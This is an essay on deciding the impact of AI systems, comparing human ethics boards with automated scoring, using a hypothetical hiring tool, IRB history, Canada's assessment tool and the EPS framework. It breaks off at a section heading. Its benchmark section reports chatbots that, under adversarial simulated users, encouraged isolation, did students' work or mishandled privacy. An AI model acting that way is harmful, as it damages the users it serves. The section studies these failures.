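# Human ethics boards and automated processes in deciding on the impact of AI systems

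## What does it mean for an ethics board to make the final decision?

An AI impact assessment is a structured study of how an AI system may affect, or has affected, people and society. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes it as a systematic search for a system's potential benefits, its risks and ways to reduce them. The practice borrows from environmental assessment. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Reisman and colleagues proposed in 2018 that anyone deploying an algorithm should first describe the system and its purpose, as builders already did for projects that might damage the surrounding land.

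Some governments now require an impact assessment. Canada requires one from federal departments that automate administrative decisions. Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires one from public bodies that use certain high-risk systems, and from private firms that score people for credit or insurance. Many other organisations do one voluntarily, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have jointly published guidance for anyone who develops, provides or uses AI (ISO/IEC, 2025).

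Suppose a company that receives several thousand job applications a year wants to buy a program that reads them and ranks the applicants, so that recruiters can interview from the top of the list. The company also has an ethics board, a group it has appointed to judge whether a project is ethically acceptable and on what conditions. If the company announces that its ethics board "makes the final decision" about the hiring program, it is still unclear which decision the board makes, how final that decision is, and how much of the ethical review was automated before it reached the board.

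### Three stages of an assessment

To begin an assessment, somebody has to find out what data the vendor trained the tool on, how it ranks different groups of applicants, and what recruiters do with the list. The employer's hiring practices matter as much as the software. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) gives a worked example with a real recruitment tool, in which the assessors mapped the vendor's product and the employer's existing hiring process separately, then combined the two maps to see how well the product fitted the process.

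Suppose the tests show that the tool puts 30% of male applicants in its top tier and 22% of equally qualified women. The eight-point gap is evidence for the board, which must then judge whether it is tolerable. That judgement may depend on how large a gap the recruiters produced without the tool, whether the vendor can narrow the tool's gap, and how much weight the company gives to equal treatment relative to speed.

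After the assessment, somebody decides whether the company will buy the tool, buy it with restrictions, or reject it. The ISO/IEC standard has separate clauses for performing the assessment, analysing its results, approving it, and monitoring afterwards.

Different people or programs can handle each stage. A program could collect all the evidence and leave the judging to the board, or the board could judge and the chief executive decide. If a board has the final say over how to describe the eight-point gap but no say over the purchase, it has much less power than "final say" implies.

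### The institutional review board as a model

The most developed model for an ethics board comes from medicine. An institutional review board (IRB), which many countries call a research ethics committee, must approve research on human subjects before it starts.

A series of abuses led to committee review. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried 23 defendants for experiments on concentration camp prisoners and convicted 16. Its judgment set out ten conditions for permissible experiments, known as the Nuremberg Code. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* (White, 2020) points out that the code had no standing in American law. Committee review arrived in the United States in 1966, when the Public Health Service began to require it for research. *Preserving Public Trust* (National Academies, 2001) records that the physician Henry Beecher published 22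 examples of unethical or questionable studies that same year.

The scandal over the Tuskegee study moved Congress to act. According to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the Public Health Service began following 600 Black men in 1932, 399 of whom had syphilis, to record how the disease progressed. The researchers did not obtain informed consent and claimed to be treating the men for "bad blood". Penicillin was the treatment of choice by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it. The study ended only in 1972, after an Associated Press report. White describes repeated earlier reviews, the last in 1969, at which officials chose to continue because they thought the data too valuable to give up.

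Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which made an IRB a condition of funding for research on human subjects. The Act covered only research that the federal health department conducted or supported, as Alexander Capron notes in a comment on The Hastings Center's *National Research Act at 50*. Other federal agencies adopted a common set of rules in 1991. By 2023 the country had about 2,300 IRBs.

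Membership rules guard against insiders approving their own work. Under HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), which covers federally funded research, an IRB needs at least five members. One must be a scientist, one must have mainly nonscientific concerns, and one must have no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest may supply information but not take part in the review. For research regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, *Organization and Personnel*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, adds that the members may not all come from one profession.

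Under eCFR's *IRB Functions and Operations*, an IRB can approve a study, require changes before it approves, or refuse. A majority of the members, including a nonscientist, must attend, and a majority of those present must vote to approve. If the board refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. A single experienced member may approve certain low-risk studies on the board's behalf, but only the full board may refuse one. After approval, the board can still suspend or end a study that breaks its requirements or causes unexpected serious harm.

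American rules direct an IRB to disregard "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", but those effects are much of what an AI impact assessment is about. If a university tested the hiring tool on volunteers, its IRB would weigh the risks to the volunteers but not what the tool might later do to job seekers across an industry. A company that buys the tool and switches it on would not normally be doing research, so no IRB would review the tool's use. Review boards need not be limited this way. Mark Rothstein and Leslie Wolf, in their essay for The Hastings Center, cite a study of 22 countries in which only the United States barred its reviewers from considering the wider social implications of research.

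AI companies have also set up ethics boards, with much looser rules. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, define an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". That definition covers committees that only advise the directors or serve as a contact point for whistleblowers, and these need never rule on a project. But they also suggest that a board could work as an IRB with a wider remit, reviewing particular releases for safety and ethics in general. This is the kind of board that might make a final decision about the hiring tool.

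### What the board decides, and how firmly

Even then, "the board decided" can describe four quite different acts.

The board may set an impact level, for instance by classing the hiring tool as high-impact. A level has an effect only through the rules attached to it. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, for example, says that outside experts must review any project at level 2 or higher.

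The board may set conditions. It could require the company to hide graduation dates from the program, to compare the rankings of men and women every quarter, and to tell applicants that software ranks them.

The board may grant or withhold permission to proceed. This is separate from setting the impact level. A board could class the tool as high-impact and still allow it, or management could ask the board only for the impact level and decide for itself whether to proceed.

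An ethics board may also have the power to halt a system that is already running. This is the hardest power to use, because circumstances will have changed since the system was introduced. Refusing a hiring tool in March disrupts the company little, but by November the company may have cut its recruiting staff in half on the assumption that the tool would stay. The board also needs fresh evidence before it can order a halt, so the power is of little use unless somebody keeps monitoring the tool and reports to the board.

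A board's acts also differ in force. An advisory opinion is a recommendation that others are free to reject. Microsoft's AETHER Committee, which Schuett and colleagues describe, advises the company's leadership in this way. A veto lets a board stop a project but not make it go ahead. A final decision takes effect unless a named body overturns it.

In practice, advice and a final decision differ in what happens if nobody else acts. If the ethics board advises against the hiring tool and the managers ignore the advice, the purchase goes through. If the board makes a final decision against the tool, the purchase stays blocked until the named body acts.

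A final decision can still be open to appeal. Schuett and colleagues imagine a contract under which a company's directors could override its ethics board by a majority at least as large as the board's. If the board rejected the hiring tool by three votes to one, the directors would need to vote at least three to one in favour of it. Under the definition used here, the board would still have made the final decision, though the directors could easily override it if they tend to vote together. In 2023 the same three researchers found only one AI ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram.

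An IRB has the final say only when it refuses a study. Officials of the institution may turn down a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. This arrangement makes sense for a body whose purpose is to protect people from harm, and a company could copy it for the hiring tool. Management could still drop the purchase because of cost, but could not revive it after the board had refused it.

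### How much of the judging a machine does

If a program only gathers test results, people still make the judgement. Automation matters more at the judging stage, which can be automated to roughly four degrees.

The mildest automated process is a fixed scoring rule. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the score determines the system's impact level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a completed form for a system used in processing claims, shows a score of 30, which gave level 1 and so no requirement for peer review. Under such a rule, the company's personnel department would answer questions about the hiring tool, and the impact level would be calculated from the answers. People exercised judgement earlier, when they chose the questions and the points for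 each answer, but they did so without examining this tool, and a danger they didn't think to ask about adds nothing to the score.

In a machine-drafted assessment, a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) reads the vendor's documents and writes a first version, which people then edit. Govers and colleagues list several existing tools that generate possible risks from a description of a system, and one that fills in parts of the assessment report in advance. They also describe a scale of human control. At one end, the program offers ideas that people can only accept or reject. In the middle, people revise its suggestions, and at the other end they start every exchange and direct what the program produces. The draft on the hiring tool might rate the risk to parents as low. A board member who has worked in recruitment could raise that rating because they know the tool will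 treat a career break as a lack of experience. If the board may only sign the draft or send it back, the arrangement is close to a machine decision.

Further along, the machine decides and people can appeal. The Government of Canada gives members of the public a version of this for decisions about themselves, listing recourse to challenge an automated decision among the requirements of its directive. If the same design were applied to whole systems, a program would approve or refuse the hiring tool and the ethics board would hear appeals. The personnel department would have every reason to appeal a refusal, but it would be content with a mistaken approval, and the applicants probably would not know that the tool existed. The board would therefore hear about mistaken refusals but very little about mistaken approvals, which are the ones that hurt people. Giving applicants notice and a right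 to appeal would help, but only those who suspected a problem would appeal.

In a fully automated process, the vendor uploads its test results, and a program unlocks the software if they meet a threshold. The ethics board may have chosen the threshold and may review a sample of cases each year, but it has not decided anything about this particular tool.

A board can make the final decision after a program gives it a score or a draft, as long as it is free to depart from that output. Under the appeal design, the board makes the final decision only in the cases that reach it. *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (Corrêa, Santos and colleagues, 2024) describes the ethical problem-solving (EPS) framework, which uses questionnaires to inform a human board, and rejects a fully automated evaluation.

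### Judging the tool and checking its rankings

The phrase "a human makes the final decision" often refers to the recruiter who looks at each ranking before inviting anyone to an interview, rather than to the ethics board. The recruiter makes decisions about applicants and the board makes them about the tool, so neither can replace the other.

Suppose the tool ranks people with a career break five places lower on average. A recruiter checking one list would see nothing odd about a woman in fourteenth place who might otherwise have been ninth. The pattern shows only in tests across hundreds of applications, which a board can demand. But a careful recruiter might catch that the program misread one applicant's foreign diploma, an error that no average would reveal.

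Canadian policy treats a human final decision and the assessment of a system as separate safeguards. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that merely assist an official, even where the official makes the final decision, so a department must still assess such a system. The assessment can itself lead to a requirement for human involvement in individual decisions, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists among the obligations at level 4, the highest.

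For the hiring tool, the board would examine the recruiter's check and might make it a condition of using the tool. It would want to know how many rankings each recruiter handles in a day, whether recruiters can see why the program placed someone low, and how often they have changed the order. If they almost never change it, the check may be a formality. A company with diligent recruiters can truthfully tell applicants that a person makes the final decision on every application, even if nobody ever decided whether the company should use the tool.

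## How does an automated score become a board's decision?

Corrêa and colleagues designed ethical problem-solving (EPS) so that a program calculates the scores and an ethics board makes the judgments. They built it for Brazil, which had no AI-specific law at the time, and imagined it as an outside service. A company without its own ethics board would submit its system to a platform, whose board would assess it. The company still answers the questions about its own system, so the independent board relies on the company for much of its evidence.

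### From answers to a number

The developer first completes a short pre-assessment that determines which longer questionnaires it must fill in. If the system uses information that identifies people, for instance, the developer must complete the privacy questionnaire. The hiring tool would certainly need that one, and probably the discrimination questionnaire.

The four questionnaires cover data protection and privacy, the protection of children and adolescents, discrimination, and consumer rights. Corrêa and colleagues chose these themes because Brazil already had plenty of law on them, so they could tie the questions to binding rules. This was a practical way to begin, but it means the themes reflect the areas where Brazilian legislators have been active. None of the four covers the environment or job losses, though an AI system can affect both.

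The developer picks from set answers, and each answer carries fixed points. Every question bears on at least three ethical principles. An answer can raise the system's impact on a principle by up to 1, leave it unchanged, or lower it by up to 1 if the developer has taken a step that reduces the harm. The program then calculates:

impact score = points scored ÷ maximum possible points

A higher score indicates a more harmful system. The division puts long and short questionnaires on the same scale. Otherwise, a system would look more harmful simply because its developer had answered more questions. The privacy questionnaire can produce separate scores for privacy, transparency and accountability, as well as an overall score.

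Only about a fifth of the scoring can lower the result. Corrêa and colleagues chose this imbalance because they mainly wanted to detect failures to comply.

Every developer also completes a survey named Ethical Troubleshoot, regardless of the pre-assessment result. It includes open-ended questions about what the system is for, who will use it, how people might use it in unintended ways, and how the developer took users' needs into account. For example, a vendor might write that it built its hiring tool for shops recruiting seasonal staff. That might not affect the score on the discrimination questionnaire, but the board would want to know it if an engineering firm planned to use the same tool to choose managers.

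### From a number to a level

The board reads the scores and the survey, then rates the system's impact as low, intermediate or high on each of six principles: fairness, privacy, transparency, reliability, truthfulness and sustainability. The scores translate into the same three classes, but the board can revise the resulting ratings. The hiring tool's final profile might show high impact on fairness, intermediate on privacy and low on sustainability.

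The scores do not fully match the six principles. Accountability can get a score in the privacy questionnaire but is not one of the board's six ratings, so a bad score matters only if the board considers it under another heading. Sustainability is one of the six, but there is no environmental questionnaire, so the board may have to rely mostly on the open-ended answers to rate it.

Each rating comes with recommendations in three parts, labelled WHY, SHOULD and HOW. WHY explains the principle and describes well-known cases in which developers neglected it. SHOULD gives the rating, the measure behind it and the steps the developer ought to take. HOW provides tools and instructions, including worked examples in code, because Corrêa and colleagues thought earlier frameworks had left developers to work out the practical part alone.

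The higher the board's rating, the more recommendations the developer receives and the stricter they are. If the board rated the hiring tool high on fairness, the SHOULD part might include a recommendation to close the gap between men and equally qualified women, and the HOW part might include instructions for the vendor's engineers on measuring the gap and retraining the program. If the rating were low, the vendor would receive fewer and less strict recommendations.

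The board sets an impact level but does not decide whether the developer may go ahead, so a company could still launch a product that the board has rated as having a high impact on privacy. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that regulators could require the procedure for products above a certain impact level, or use it for certification. They accept that without such support the industry might not adopt it.

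The paper also does not measure how well the procedure works. It describes a hypothetical Brazilian organisation that submits a product under a confidentiality agreement, receives its ratings and improves the product with the recommended tools. At the time, the researchers had released a simple demonstration and the supporting materials, and still planned to test the full service in Brazil. The paper therefore gives no reason to think that two boards would rate the same answers alike, or that developers would follow the recommendations.

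### Two systems with the same score

An invented example shows why the board still has work to do after the program finishes. Two vendors each offer the company a hiring tool and answer the same ten questions. Eight questions about harms can each add 1 point, and two about safeguards can each subtract 1.

| Question | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks equally qualified women lower | Yes (+1) | No |
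| Ranks people with career breaks lower | Yes (+1) | Yes (+1) |
| Rejects low-ranked applicants before anyone reads their applications | Yes (+1) | No |
| Gives applicants no explanation | Yes (+1) | Yes (+1) |
| Misreads foreign diplomas | No | Yes (+1) |
| Estimates age from graduation dates | No | Yes (+1) |
| Uses applicants' social media posts | No | Yes (+1) |
| Keeps applications for years | No | Yes (+1) |
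| Staff compare men's and women's rankings every quarter | No | Yes (−1) |
| Applicants can ask a person to reconsider | No | Yes (−1) |
| **Score** | **4/8 = 0.5** | **(6 − 2)/8 = 0.5** |

System A has four harms and no safeguards, while system B has six harms and two safeguards. A board that saw only the two scores would have no reason to treat the systems differently.

To tell them apart, the board has to ask what the harms are and how many people they affect. If A rejects half of 4,000 applicants unread and ranks women too low, hundreds of women may lose a period of work or a better job. Keeping old applications for years is also a fault, but the vendor might fix it in an afternoon by changing a setting. The board should find out which of the other problems are as easy to fix.

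It also has to ask whether B's safeguards address B's harms, because the arithmetic lets each safeguard cancel one whole harm whether or not it does. The quarterly comparison of men and women might reveal the effect of the career-break penalty, if more women than men in the applicant pool have taken breaks, but it will do nothing about the social media posts. Someone whose diploma the program misread could ask for reconsideration, but may never suspect a mistake because B gives applicants no explanation.

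The board may also refuse to accept some harms, whatever the benefits. If ranking equally qualified women lower is unlawful, the board might reject A's design however well A did on the other nine questions. Adding up the scores cannot account for that objection unless somebody writes a special rule for it.

The tie depends on every answer being worth one point. If the lower ranking of women counted for two points, the maximum would be 9, and A would score 5/9 (0.56) against 4/9 (0.44) for B. If each safeguard subtracted only half a point, A would stay at 0.5 and B would rise to 5/8 (about 0.63). A person chose those weights, probably long before either vendor applied, and that choice determines which tool looks worse.

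EPS would distinguish the two tools better than this single score does, because it also reports a score for each principle. B's use of social media posts would presumably raise its privacy score, and A's treatment of women would raise its fairness score. But two tools can still tie on a principle such as fairness, because quite different kinds of unfairness may add up to the same number.

Corrêa and colleagues themselves question how far anyone can translate legal standards into a cardinal scale, on which the distances between numbers are meaningful. If zero means no harm, a system that scores 0.6 on such a scale should be twice as harmful as one that scores 0.3. Laws are rarely written to support such comparisons. A court can find that a firm broke both a child protection rule and a consumer rule without deciding how many breaches of one equal a breach of the other.

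The researchers connect this with an unsolved problem in moral philosophy, how to compare the amounts of value that different ethical theories assign. If one person thinks unequal treatment is a wrong that no benefit can offset, and another thinks it is one harm among several, they have no common unit for agreeing on its weight. Corrêa and colleagues kept the scores anyway because a board needs information it can take in quickly, but they say other methods of producing the three classes might work better. These doubts give a board good reason to read the individual answers before it accepts the suggested class.

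### When the score decides

The risk questions in the Canadian federal government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment are worth up to 169 points. The program converts a department's result to a percentage of the maximum. That percentage determines the impact level, which in turn determines many of the department's duties.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Outside review | Decisions about individuals | Approval |
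|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| 2: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| 3: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must make the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| 4: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must make the final decision | The Treasury Board |

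The last two columns follow the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The deputy head is the department's top civil servant, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers. At the two highest levels, someone has to give permission, which EPS never requires, but the score determines whether a system needs that permission.

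Some of the choices about how to allocate points are debatable. Questions about data can add up to 55 points, almost the same as the 52 for questions about the system's effects on people, their rights and the environment. The type of decision, such as whether it concerns health or a fishing licence, can add only 8.

The program scores safeguards separately, using questions about mitigation that are worth up to 77 points in total. If a department earns at least 80% of those points, the program takes 15% off the risk score; otherwise, it takes off nothing.

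Suppose a system has a risk score of 95, which is 56% of the maximum and puts it at level 3. With 61 mitigation points, the department falls just short of the 80% needed for the deduction, and the system stays at level 3. With 62, the risk score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and the system drops to level 2. Under the 2023 duties, it could then decide cases with no person involved and would no longer need the deputy head's approval. The deduction cannot move a system down by more than one level, because it removes at most 15 percentage points and each level spans about 25.

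The Canadian rule would also break the tie between the two invented hiring tools, which come out equal when each safeguard cancels a harm. With the same answers, A would score 50%, which is level 2. B would start at 75%, and its two safeguards would together reduce that score by 15%, to about 64%, which is level 3 and therefore worse than A.

People still exercise judgement in the Canadian assessment, but mostly before the tool calculates the score. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) shows that departments rate the likely effects on rights, dignity, health and economic interests, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and must explain each rating in writing. If a department finds that its system performs differently for different groups, it also answers a yes-or-no question about whether the difference is justified.

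An ethics board would face that question about the hiring tool's eight-point gap between men and women. It might spend an afternoon on the question and ask the recruiters for their own figures. On the Canadian form, the team that wants to use the system can settle the question by ticking a box, though the team must also describe the difference and any remedy.

How to score missing information is another such choice. If a department does not know an answer, the Government of Canada instructs it to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious when the question is about a safeguard, because the department gets no credit for something it cannot confirm. But when the question is about a risk, a department that has not investigated a danger can end up with a lower score than one that found it. An ethics board could instead treat an unanswered question as a reason to wait.

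Outside experts provide the main check on the answers. The Government of Canada expects them to compare the answers with the available evidence and confirm the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should not continue until the department has dealt with it. They can change the level by getting an answer corrected, but the formula still calculates it. The department may reject their other recommendations if it gives reasons.

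Level 1 systems need no outside review, so a department that underrates its system's effects may also avoid the experts who would have noticed the mistake. Departments must publish their results, so a reader who checks them could still spot an implausible answer.

### Who chooses the questions

Any score also depends on which questions people decided to include. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tested how the choice of questions affects the people who fill in the forms. They put 38 students from a university course on AI and society into teams, gave them roles such as product manager or user representative, and had each team assess an imaginary video chatbot. Half the teams assessed a general-purpose version, and the rest assessed one that conducted first interviews with job candidates. Each team used one of three real questionnaires, from the Canadian government,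 Microsoft or the US federal Chief Information Officers Council.

Before and after the exercise, the students named the value they thought most urgent for their product, such as fairness or safety. Half changed their answer. Their new concerns tended to match the form they had used. Five students who had completed Microsoft's form listed stereotyping among their top concerns afterwards, and no student with another form did. Several who had completed the American form, the only one of the three with a question about under-18s, raised the effects on children.

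This was a small classroom exercise, and the researchers ran no significance tests. The students also talked with their teammates throughout the session, which could by itself have changed some minds. But conversation alone does not easily explain why the new concerns followed the wording of the forms. A board that relies on one questionnaire may likewise think hard about the harms it lists and overlook others. EPS's open-ended survey gives the board some protection against this, as does a board member who asks about something that appears in neither the questionnaire nor the survey.

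The forms change over time. An earlier version of the Canadian assessment had 51 risk questions and 34 about mitigation, according to the Government of Canada; the current one has 65 and 41. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that officials have also revised the scoring method and call the assessment a work in progress. That seems the right attitude, but it means a system's score can change even if the system doesn't. A board comparing this year's hiring tool with one it reviewed three years ago would need to check that both vendors answered the same questions.

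### Benchmark results as evidence

Questionnaires record what a developer reports about a system, whereas benchmarks test what the system does. A benchmark is a standard set of tests that researchers run on many AI models. Most measure ability, such as skill at mathematics, but some now measure how models treat their users.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), collects 809 such measures from 26 benchmarks. Of these, 460 test for something desirable, such as encouraging users to reason for themselves, and 349 for something harmful, such as encouraging them to cut themselves off from friends.

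For each measure, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. A second model then played the user in a conversation of up to six turns with the model under test. It had secret instructions to provoke a failure, for example by repeating a request or rejecting the first answer. A third model read the conversation and judged whether the behaviour had occurred. Testing ten models this way produced 48,540 conversations.

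The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. The models were tested under pressure, and would probably fail less often with users who were not trying to make them fail. The researchers also did not follow real users to see whether they came to any harm.

Suppose the company wants a chatbot to answer applicants' questions. ImpactBench would give the company's ethics board useful evidence about the underlying model, and the board could ask the vendor to repeat the relevant tests with the product's own instructions in place. The benchmark would be much less useful for assessing the tool that ranks applicants, because most of its measures concern the person talking to the model, and the people whom a ranking harms may never interact with the tool.

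The judge model's verdicts are fairly consistent, but not enough to make a single result decisive. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had it assess the same 240 conversations three times, it gave the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them. In a separate check, the majority view of 19 outside experts matched the judge in 83.3% of the cases reviewed. On four measures that several experts rated, pairs of experts gave matching ratings only 44% to 73% of the time. Awkwardly, the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models under test, and it came second overall on both kinds of measure.

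Some of that disagreement is about values. In one test, a simulated user was torn between a secure but stagnant job and a better one in another city. The model first helped the user compare them. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." The researchers present this as a failure because the model made the choice for the user. A board member might agree, or might think an adult who asks three times for a recommendation is entitled to one.

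Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that their measures rest on normative assumptions of this kind. They call the measures informed judgements about which behaviour is desirable, and publish them so that others can criticise and revise them. They also accept that one group may contest another's criteria, and that some criteria that suit one culture may not suit another.

People who accept every measure can still disagree about how to combine them. In the main results, each conversation counts equally, so a benchmark with more measures has more influence. One of the 26 benchmarks, a Stanford catalogue of chatbot harms, supplies 109 of the 349 harmful behaviours. The researchers therefore also calculated results with each benchmark counted equally, and some models changed places. On avoiding harm, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from second to fourth and Claude Sonnet 5 rose from fourth to second,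 though the scores were close.

If the company required any model behind its chatbot to avoid harm at least 60% of the time, the choice of weighting would affect how many models passed. Four of the ten would pass if every conversation counted equally, but only one, GPT-5.6 Terra, would pass if every benchmark counted equally. Neither weighting is obviously correct. The first gives more weight to harms that researchers have divided into more measures, and the second gives a benchmark with a single harmful behaviour as much weight as the Stanford catalogue.

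A board can use the scores for individual topics instead of the total. On average, the models avoided harmful behaviour in 73% of conversations about privacy and security but in only 16% of those about learning, where they tended to do students' work for them. If a chatbot will handle applicants' personal details and never help with homework, the board could reasonably ignore the learning score and ask the vendor about the 27% of privacy and security conversations in which the models did not avoid harmful behaviour.

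## Why keep the ethical decision for people?

EPS leaves the judging to people because Corrêa and colleagues do not agree that ethical evaluations of human issues should be "a matter of non-human deliberation". They give this reason in a single sentence, compare their board to a medical ethics board, and then discuss who should sit on it.

The paper offers little argument for keeping the ethical decision for people. The closest it comes is a footnote that defines a "human-centered evaluation" as ethical deliberation that requires human involvement. By that definition a program cannot carry one out, but the footnote doesn't explain why such an evaluation is desirable. The researchers concede that the human element is a weakness, because it comes down to "the biased and subjective view of a group of individuals". They also worry that a bad board could turn their service into ethics washing,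 the use of ethics procedures to look responsible without changing anything. They still refuse to automate ethics, and suggest training boards better.

Their position also leaves open how much people have to do. Suppose a large company considers 300 AI tools a year. Its ethics board could decide every case itself. It could set the rules, by choosing the questions, the points and the pass mark, and let a program apply them. Or the program's verdict could stand unless the board overturned it, which might mean looking closely at a dozen disputed tools. Each arrangement keeps people in charge in some sense, but a good argument for one may not support the other two.

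### What EPS takes from Rahel Jaeggi

EPS has a philosophical basis in *Critique of Forms of Life*, by the German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi. Jaeggi defines a form of life as a cluster of social practices, such as the family, through which people deal with shared problems. Corrêa and colleagues describe how the extended rural household of feudal times gave way to the middle-class nuclear family as economic conditions and people's expectations of family life changed. Patchwork families may be a response to problems that the nuclear family did not solve.

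Norms are the shared standards by which people judge conduct. Susen (2022) explains in *Between forms of life and immanent criticism* that Jaeggi's view implies that people make these norms and can therefore change them. Anyone may also ask for the reason behind a norm, and tradition alone is a poor answer. For Jaeggi, a good justification must show that the norm helps a practice to function and that the practice is worth having.

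Jaeggi's method, immanent criticism, begins with the standards that a practice already contains. For example, a company might claim to hire on merit, and its recruiters might treat an unbroken career as a sign of merit. A critic could object that the recruiters pass over capable parents and so fail by the company's own standard. Jaeggi would want the critic to ask also whether this idea of merit is any good if it leads recruiters to do that. The company may have to change both its hiring and its idea of merit.

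This gives some support to the EPS position. A scoring rule that measures a hiring tool against a standard cannot show that the standard itself has gone wrong. People have to work that out, and Corrêa and colleagues expect that work never to end. They warn that their principles, legal sources and recommended tools will all go out of date.

However, Jaeggi's account describes how whole societies revise their norms, so it does not show that a board must decide every case. Susen notes that a norm's author is often hard to identify. A board of five people has no special place in this process of revision. If people revised a questionnaire every year in response to complaints and a program applied it in between, norms would still change through social practice. And as Corrêa and colleagues read Jaeggi, nobody can establish that a recommendation is valid until people have tackled the problem it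 was meant to solve. Evidence from the hiring tool's first year of use is therefore at least as important as who approved the tool.

If anything, Jaeggi's view favours hearing from the people who live with a practice. Susen warns critics against imposing criteria that ignore those people's experience. But a practice can exclude some people from discussion of its purpose. If managers and recruiters alone define commitment to a job, parents returning to work may have no say, and an ethics board made up of managers would leave them out too.

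In a thesis on Jaeggi, Santos, one of the designers of EPS, proposes adding genealogy, a critical history of how a practice arose, to turn Jaeggi's theory into practical criticism. For the hiring tool, this might mean investigating who first treated a gap in a CV as a warning sign and whose interests that served.

Anyone who wants people to decide each case will therefore need arguments from elsewhere. Five are common.

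### Choosing between harms

The first reason is that no amount of data can settle how to weigh one harm against another. Suppose 500 men and 500 women, all equally well qualified, apply for jobs, and the vendor of the hiring tool offers two settings. The first setting wrongly leaves 30 men and 70 women out of the top tier, and the second wrongly leaves out 65 men and 65 women.

More testing would make those figures more precise, but it would not determine which setting the company should choose. The second setting treats men and women alike, but it leaves out 35 more men and only five fewer women, a net increase of 30 people. One manager might think equal treatment justifies that result, while another might think it absurd to disappoint so many more men to help five women. They could agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do. Philosophers often trace the general point to David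 Hume, who observed in the eighteenth century that writers move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step.

The obvious reply is that people can make the value choice once and leave the rest to a machine. Let the company count one point of harm for each person wrongly left out, plus *w* points for each person by which the men's and women's totals differ:

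first setting: 100 + 40*w*

second setting: 130 + 0*w* = 130

The second setting is better whenever *w* is above 0.75. The program will select the second setting if the managers choose a weight of 1, and the first if they choose 0.5. In both cases, the managers decide how much equality matters and the program only does the arithmetic. Corrêa and colleagues made a similar decision when they fixed the points for each answer in their questionnaires.

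I think this reply succeeds against the claim that people must decide every case.

This leaves the claim that people must set the rules, which is still a demanding task. People often discover what weight they can accept only by looking at real cases. A manager who chose 0.5 in the abstract might read the names of the 70 women and decide that the figure was too low. So whoever sets the weights should keep reviewing them against actual results.

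The people who set the weights in an automated process also need to know that they are doing so. Mökander (2023), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, points out that automation leaves less room for ethical deliberation within a decision process, and moves the burden from the officials who deal with the public to the system's developers. An engineer who enters 0.5 as a convenient default has made a moral choice for thousands of applicants, perhaps without realising it. A language model may have no such figure to inspect, and its verdicts will reflect a weighting of the harms that nobody at the company chose.

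### Someone to answer for the decision

Another argument is that people can be held responsible for a bad decision. Suppose a program approves the hiring tool, and a year later the company finds that the tool has turned away hundreds of capable disabled applicants. Those applicants may want somebody to answer for the approval, and it would be pointless to blame or punish the program.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) is the classic version of this worry. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is held responsible for what it does. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither could have predicted, even in principle, and Matthias concludes that they then cannot be morally responsible or liable for its behaviour. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, which leaves society with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

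How much of this applies to impact assessment depends on the program. A fixed scoring rule creates no responsibility gap, because anyone with the form can work out the score in advance. If the result is bad, an investigator can trace it to the person who chose the points or the person who gave a false answer. A language model that approves tools is closer to what Matthias described, since its makers cannot reliably predict whether it will approve a particular tool.

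Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that there are four responsibility gaps. There may be nobody who deserves blame. The people involved may be unable to explain their own part in the decision to those it harmed. A public body may be unable to account for itself to citizens. And the people who build or use a system may fail to recognise, or to act on, their duty to prevent harm. This last gap can open before anything has gone wrong. For example, personnel managers who expect a program to catch every problem may stop looking for problems themselves.

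However, organisations routinely answer for things that no individual in them intended or foresaw. The company chose to rely on the program, and it can apologise, pay compensation and appear in court. Committees also tend to divide blame so that each member bears little of it. If a board of seven approves the tool unanimously, each member can truthfully say that it would have gone ahead without their vote.

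This reply deals better with compensation than with explanation. A court can make the company pay without finding anyone who understood why the tool had seemed acceptable. To explain the approval, somebody must have examined it closely enough to defend it, and to take responsibility for it, they must have been able to stop it. This is a reason to give a named person or body the power to overturn the program's verdict, with enough time and information to use that power. It doesn't require them to reach every verdict from scratch. But if they just sign whatever the program produces, they can be blamed for the approval without having added any control over it.

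### Reasons that people can challenge

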